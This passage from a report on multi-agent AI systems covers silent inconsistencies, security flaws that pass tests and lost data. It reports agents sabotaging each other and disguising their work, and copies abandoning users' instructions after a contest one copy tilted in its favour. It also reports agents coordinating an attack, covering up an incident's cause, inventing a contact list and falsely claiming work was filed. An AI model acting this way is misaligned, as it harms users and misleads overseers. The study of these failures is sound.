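| What the copy tests | The gateway rejects a user who hasn't logged in | A request for invoice 512 returns invoice 512 |

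Both copies' tests pass before and after the merge. An integration test in which a customer opens her own invoice also passes. But any customer can now read everyone else's invoices by changing the number in the request.

Here each side leaves a duty to the other, which is one of the kinds of silent inconsistency described earlier. It is worse than most because the program works correctly for honest users, so nobody complains. A test exposes the flaw only if it includes a request that should fail, such as logging in as one customer and asking for another's invoice.

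One line in the contract would prevent the flaw: "The service checks that the invoice belongs to the user." Meyer's rule would allow only that one check. For permissions, it may be wiser for both programs to check, since a missing check can do a lot of harm and a duplicate adds little work. The contract should then require both checks, because otherwise both could disappear, as the two email checks did.

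An agent working alone can also leave out a security check. In a case from *SecProbe* (2026), a program had to serve files only to registered callers. The agent blocked requests for files outside the permitted folder, but an unregistered guest could still get the files inside it. So a missing check in divided work doesn't by itself show that dividing the work caused the omission.

Responsibility can also go unassigned when a system combines two protocols, the sets of rules that agents use to call tools or talk to each other. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) modelled eight combinations of protocols and found sequences of events that broke 30 of 43 security requirements. The component that connects two protocols often makes the most important security decisions, but typically neither protocol's security rules cover it.

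### Evidence on security flaws and lost data

Bai, Waseem and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence on security in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities*. They gave 150 security-related Python tasks to seven agent systems, all running GPT-4o-mini. Four systems divided the work among roles such as planner, engineer and reviewer, and three used a single agent. In 170 of the 1,030 valid runs, the code passed its functional checks but contained a security flaw, which the researchers confirmed by hand.

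The multi-agent systems produced 115 of these failures and the single-agent systems produced 55. Adjusted for the number of systems of each kind, the failures occurred in roughly 19% of multi-agent runs and 12% of single-agent runs. Most of the difference comes from flaws that were not in the original code. Two of the multi-agent systems, ChatDev and MetaGPT, also write configuration files and other supporting material, which gives them more places to add a flaw.

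In one task, a program had to read a file that the user named. The planner split this into reading the file and formatting the response, but left out the need to restrict users to a permitted folder. The engineer followed the plan, and the reviewer approved the result after checking only that it worked. The copies all worked from the same incomplete plan and didn't disagree about anything.

Nine failures are closer to the invoice example. In these, the code was safe only under conditions nobody had specified, and some of it accepted input from another part of the system without checking it. On 26 tasks, at least three of the seven systems produced the same type of flaw, and these cases account for 107 of the 170 failures. The model or the tasks may therefore explain much of the result. Bai and colleagues say their design can't separate these influences.

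*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studied deliberate attacks rather than drift. It found exploitable code in 53% to 86% of cases when an attacker split the work into harmless-looking requests, compared with at most 20.4% after one direct request. Other evidence is scarce. Of the 114 studies covered by the review *LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems for Code Generation* (2026), 11 report any security problem and three report vulnerabilities in the code.

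The evidence that parallel agents lose data is more direct. Khan attached four agents to one shared block of memory in Letta, a system for agents with long-term memory. In each of six rounds, each agent had to read a shared plan and add its next step. Of the 24 additions, 18 disappeared without an error message because a later write replaced them. Letta's documentation warns about this and advises giving each agent its own section. The lost update that Khan reproduced in deer-flow made a to-do list vanish at the end of a run. Neither result shows how often agents lose data in everyday use.

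Lyu and colleagues had two agents work at the same time, without coordination, on pairs of office and server-maintenance tasks. Only 13% of trials ended in a state that could have resulted from doing the two tasks one after the other, in either order. This rate doesn't apply to ordinary work because the researchers designed all ten pairs so that the two tasks were likely to interfere with each other.

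No study appears to have isolated assumption drift as the cause of a security flaw or a loss of data. In Letta, the agents lost data by overwriting each other, whether or not their assumptions differed. A cleaner test would compare one copy writing both the gateway and the service with two copies writing one each, and run both arrangements with and without a contract that assigns the permission check. If the flaw appeared mainly when two copies worked without such a contract, drift would be the likely cause.

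Copies can be consistent and still be unsafe. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that every leading coding agent it tested reproduced security flaws from existing code. The agents later reviewed their own work and, in an average of 69.9% of reviews, identified the flaws they had introduced. An instruction to follow the surrounding code can therefore help copies use the same date format but also spread a flaw that the model can recognise.

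### A flooded queue and a fight over a server

Two experiments that Anthropic published in August 2026 show parallel copies doing harm for other reasons. In one, agents had to get jobs through a system with limited capacity and had no other way to coordinate. They quickly set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests.

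The agents made similar choices, as copies often do. Sending frequent requests can help one agent if the others wait, but when every agent does it, the requests overload the system. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents could agree on rules, but says its success would depend on the model and its instructions. A limit enforced by the queue wouldn't need the agents' agreement. The published figures cover a single run, so they show how bad the problem can get but not what is typical.

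In the other experiment, three copies of one model shared a machine, and each had to convert the same Python program into a different language. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes with each model.

With every model, the copies soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down each other's programs, blocked each other's access and disguised their own work. The outcomes varied widely by model:

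- Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6: most episodes ended by force or never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved.
- Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview: most episodes settled within two hours. In some of the Mythos Preview episodes, one copy won by force and then reversed what it had done before a truce.
- Mythos 5: 98% of episodes, or about 118 of 120, ended in a truce, though some of these also involved force first.

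The 98% figure describes how the episodes ended, but a copy can do real damage before it reconciles with the others. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action faster.

A truce doesn't always give the users what they asked for. In many of the successful episodes, the copies cleaned up, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. But in several Mythos 5 episodes, they held a contest for the fastest program, and the losers abandoned their users' instructions. The users should have made that decision. The copy working in Rust, one of the three languages, had looked for a test that would seem fair but that Rust would probably win.

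The conflict began because the copies had incompatible instructions. The program couldn't be moved to three languages at once, and better guesses about unstated details would not have changed that. A false belief then made the conflict worse. Each copy saw its work disappear, didn't know what the other copies had been told to do, and concluded that they were saboteurs. Only this false belief fits the broad definition of drift. An orchestrator dividing a single request has less reason to give contradictory instructions, although two users sharing a server easily could.

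Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post for the Cooperative AI Foundation, treats this experiment as part of a wider problem. Developers want agents that cooperate, but agents that readily defer to a group may join it in doing harm. Agents that hold firmly to their own task may resist such a group, but they may also fight with anyone in their way. Training copies to work together better could therefore reduce drift while making them more likely to go along with a harmful group.

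Anderson's main evidence is a set of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI agents coordinated an attack on the company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI believes that training agents to work as subagents contributed to their deference. These incidents involved unwanted cooperation, so they don't show drift, but they do support two of Anderson's other points, that agents that are safe alone may not be safe as a group and that when one copy goes wrong, others in the same situation may follow. Anderson therefore recommends monitoring a group of agents with a different model, ideally one from another model family. Many details of the Hugging Face incident remain unclear, and Anderson calls some of these conclusions speculative.

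### Filled gaps and records that disagree

A copy that receives an incomplete brief can ask for the missing detail or fill it in itself. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for an Australian government department, illustrates the danger of filling it in with a travel request. A contractor needs to fly to Sydney, and a chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in plain text. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

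Reid and colleagues recommend a form with a field for each necessary detail. An empty "departure airport" field would make the booking agent stop and ask. This is a sound way to catch gaps that somebody has foreseen. In the invoice example, the form would work only if it had a field for the program that checks ownership.

*Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (Shekkizhar, Jwalapuram and colleagues, 2026) examines more than 2,500 runs in which agents represented different people or organisations, each with private documents and permissions, and sorts the failures into 20 types. The agents used several models, so they were often not copies. The study relies partly on automatic labelling and makes claims only about which failures occur, not how often.

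Some agents assumed that evidence missing from their own files did not exist or was unavailable. In a legal task, the lead agent wrote that an expert's report had not been provided. Another agent in its directory had the report, but the lead never asked. A reader of the finished memo would have no reason to think the report was available.

In other runs, an agent obtained a protective condition and then failed to pass it on. One coordinator asked a legal specialist about a customer's discount and received an approval with conditions, including a 7% renewal cap. It never sent these conditions to the agent responsible for the customer's record, and the final record lacked the agreed limits.

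Two parties' records can also contradict each other. After a simulated security incident, the agent in charge blamed a fault in a content-delivery service, while the agent examining the evidence blamed a misused access token. The system accepted both records. The agent in charge was covering up the real cause and had withheld the decisive entry, so drift didn't cause this contradiction. But honest copies working from different facts could file the same two records, and nothing in the protocol would reconcile them.

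Other agents avoided the problem by comparing their records before filing them. In one negotiation over cloud computing, the buyer's agent listed the terms it was about to file (12 months, $7,900 a month and a 12% discount) and asked the seller's agent to report any difference first. This takes one message and catches any disagreement on the listed terms, but not a mistake that both sides share.

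### What makes a mismatch dangerous

Whether a mismatch becomes a safety problem depends largely on whether anyone can undo its effects. In the earlier calculation, dividing a job saved time if a mismatch that took 30 minutes to repair occurred in fewer than a third of jobs. If the mismatch instead deletes records that take 50 hours to rebuild, dividing the job saves time only if this happens in fewer than one job in 300. If nobody can rebuild the records, or a customer has already read someone else's invoice, the loss can't be measured in repair time.

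Lyu and colleagues handle this by having each tool prepare a way to reverse its action before it acts. A tool that deletes a database, for example, first saves a copy. Sending an email or making a payment can't be reversed, so their system delays such actions until every agent earlier in a fixed order has finished. Reid and colleagues would have a person review high-impact or irreversible actions and let automatic rules handle low-risk, reversible ones. They warn that people asked to approve too many requests stop examining them properly.

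Weak tests let a mismatch go unnoticed until it does harm. In a task that Bai and colleagues describe, an agent had to repair a program that passed outside input to the computer's command line. The agent limited the input's length but kept the dangerous command. The tests passed because they used only harmless input. A long delay before faulty code is used can also hide a mismatch. The faulty trial service in Lyu and colleagues' experiment would have raised no alarm until a later release sent users to it.

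Someone also has to be responsible for the combined result. If customers' invoices leak, either copy could have added the missing check, so it isn't useful to ask which one caused the leak. Reid and colleagues use the term diffuse causation for harm that comes from several actions that were each reasonable on their own. They recommend naming the people responsible before the work begins and logging each agent's actions under its own identity. They also want someone to check the finished system against the user's original request, because each agent normally checks only its own part.

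An owner who relies on the agents' own reports can still miss the problem. In all the runs they studied, Shekkizhar and colleagues found no agent that checked another agent's factual claim against a source. One specialist reported "Approved and filed", but its lead found no approval record in the expected place.

Unchecked claims can also become harder to correct once other agents build on them. Reid and colleagues describe a public experiment in which agents from several companies were organising an event. One agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file with a matching name. Other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four of them searched for it over four days, although people repeatedly told them there was no list.

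Even an accurate-looking log may not show what happened. Khan asked a single agent to set up a database using five tools that had to run in order. LangGraph, a popular framework for building agents, started the tools at the same time, so the fastest finished first. In some runs, the system sent live traffic to a database that didn't exist yet. Khan simulated the tools' effects and delays, but the framework and the model's requests were real. The agent requested several tools at once in 33 cases. The log listed the results in the intended order every time, but in 24 of those cases the actions had taken effect in a different order.

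An owner therefore has to inspect the result itself. In the invoice example, both copies could honestly report that their access checks worked, since the gateway rejects users who haven't logged in and the service receives requests only from the gateway.
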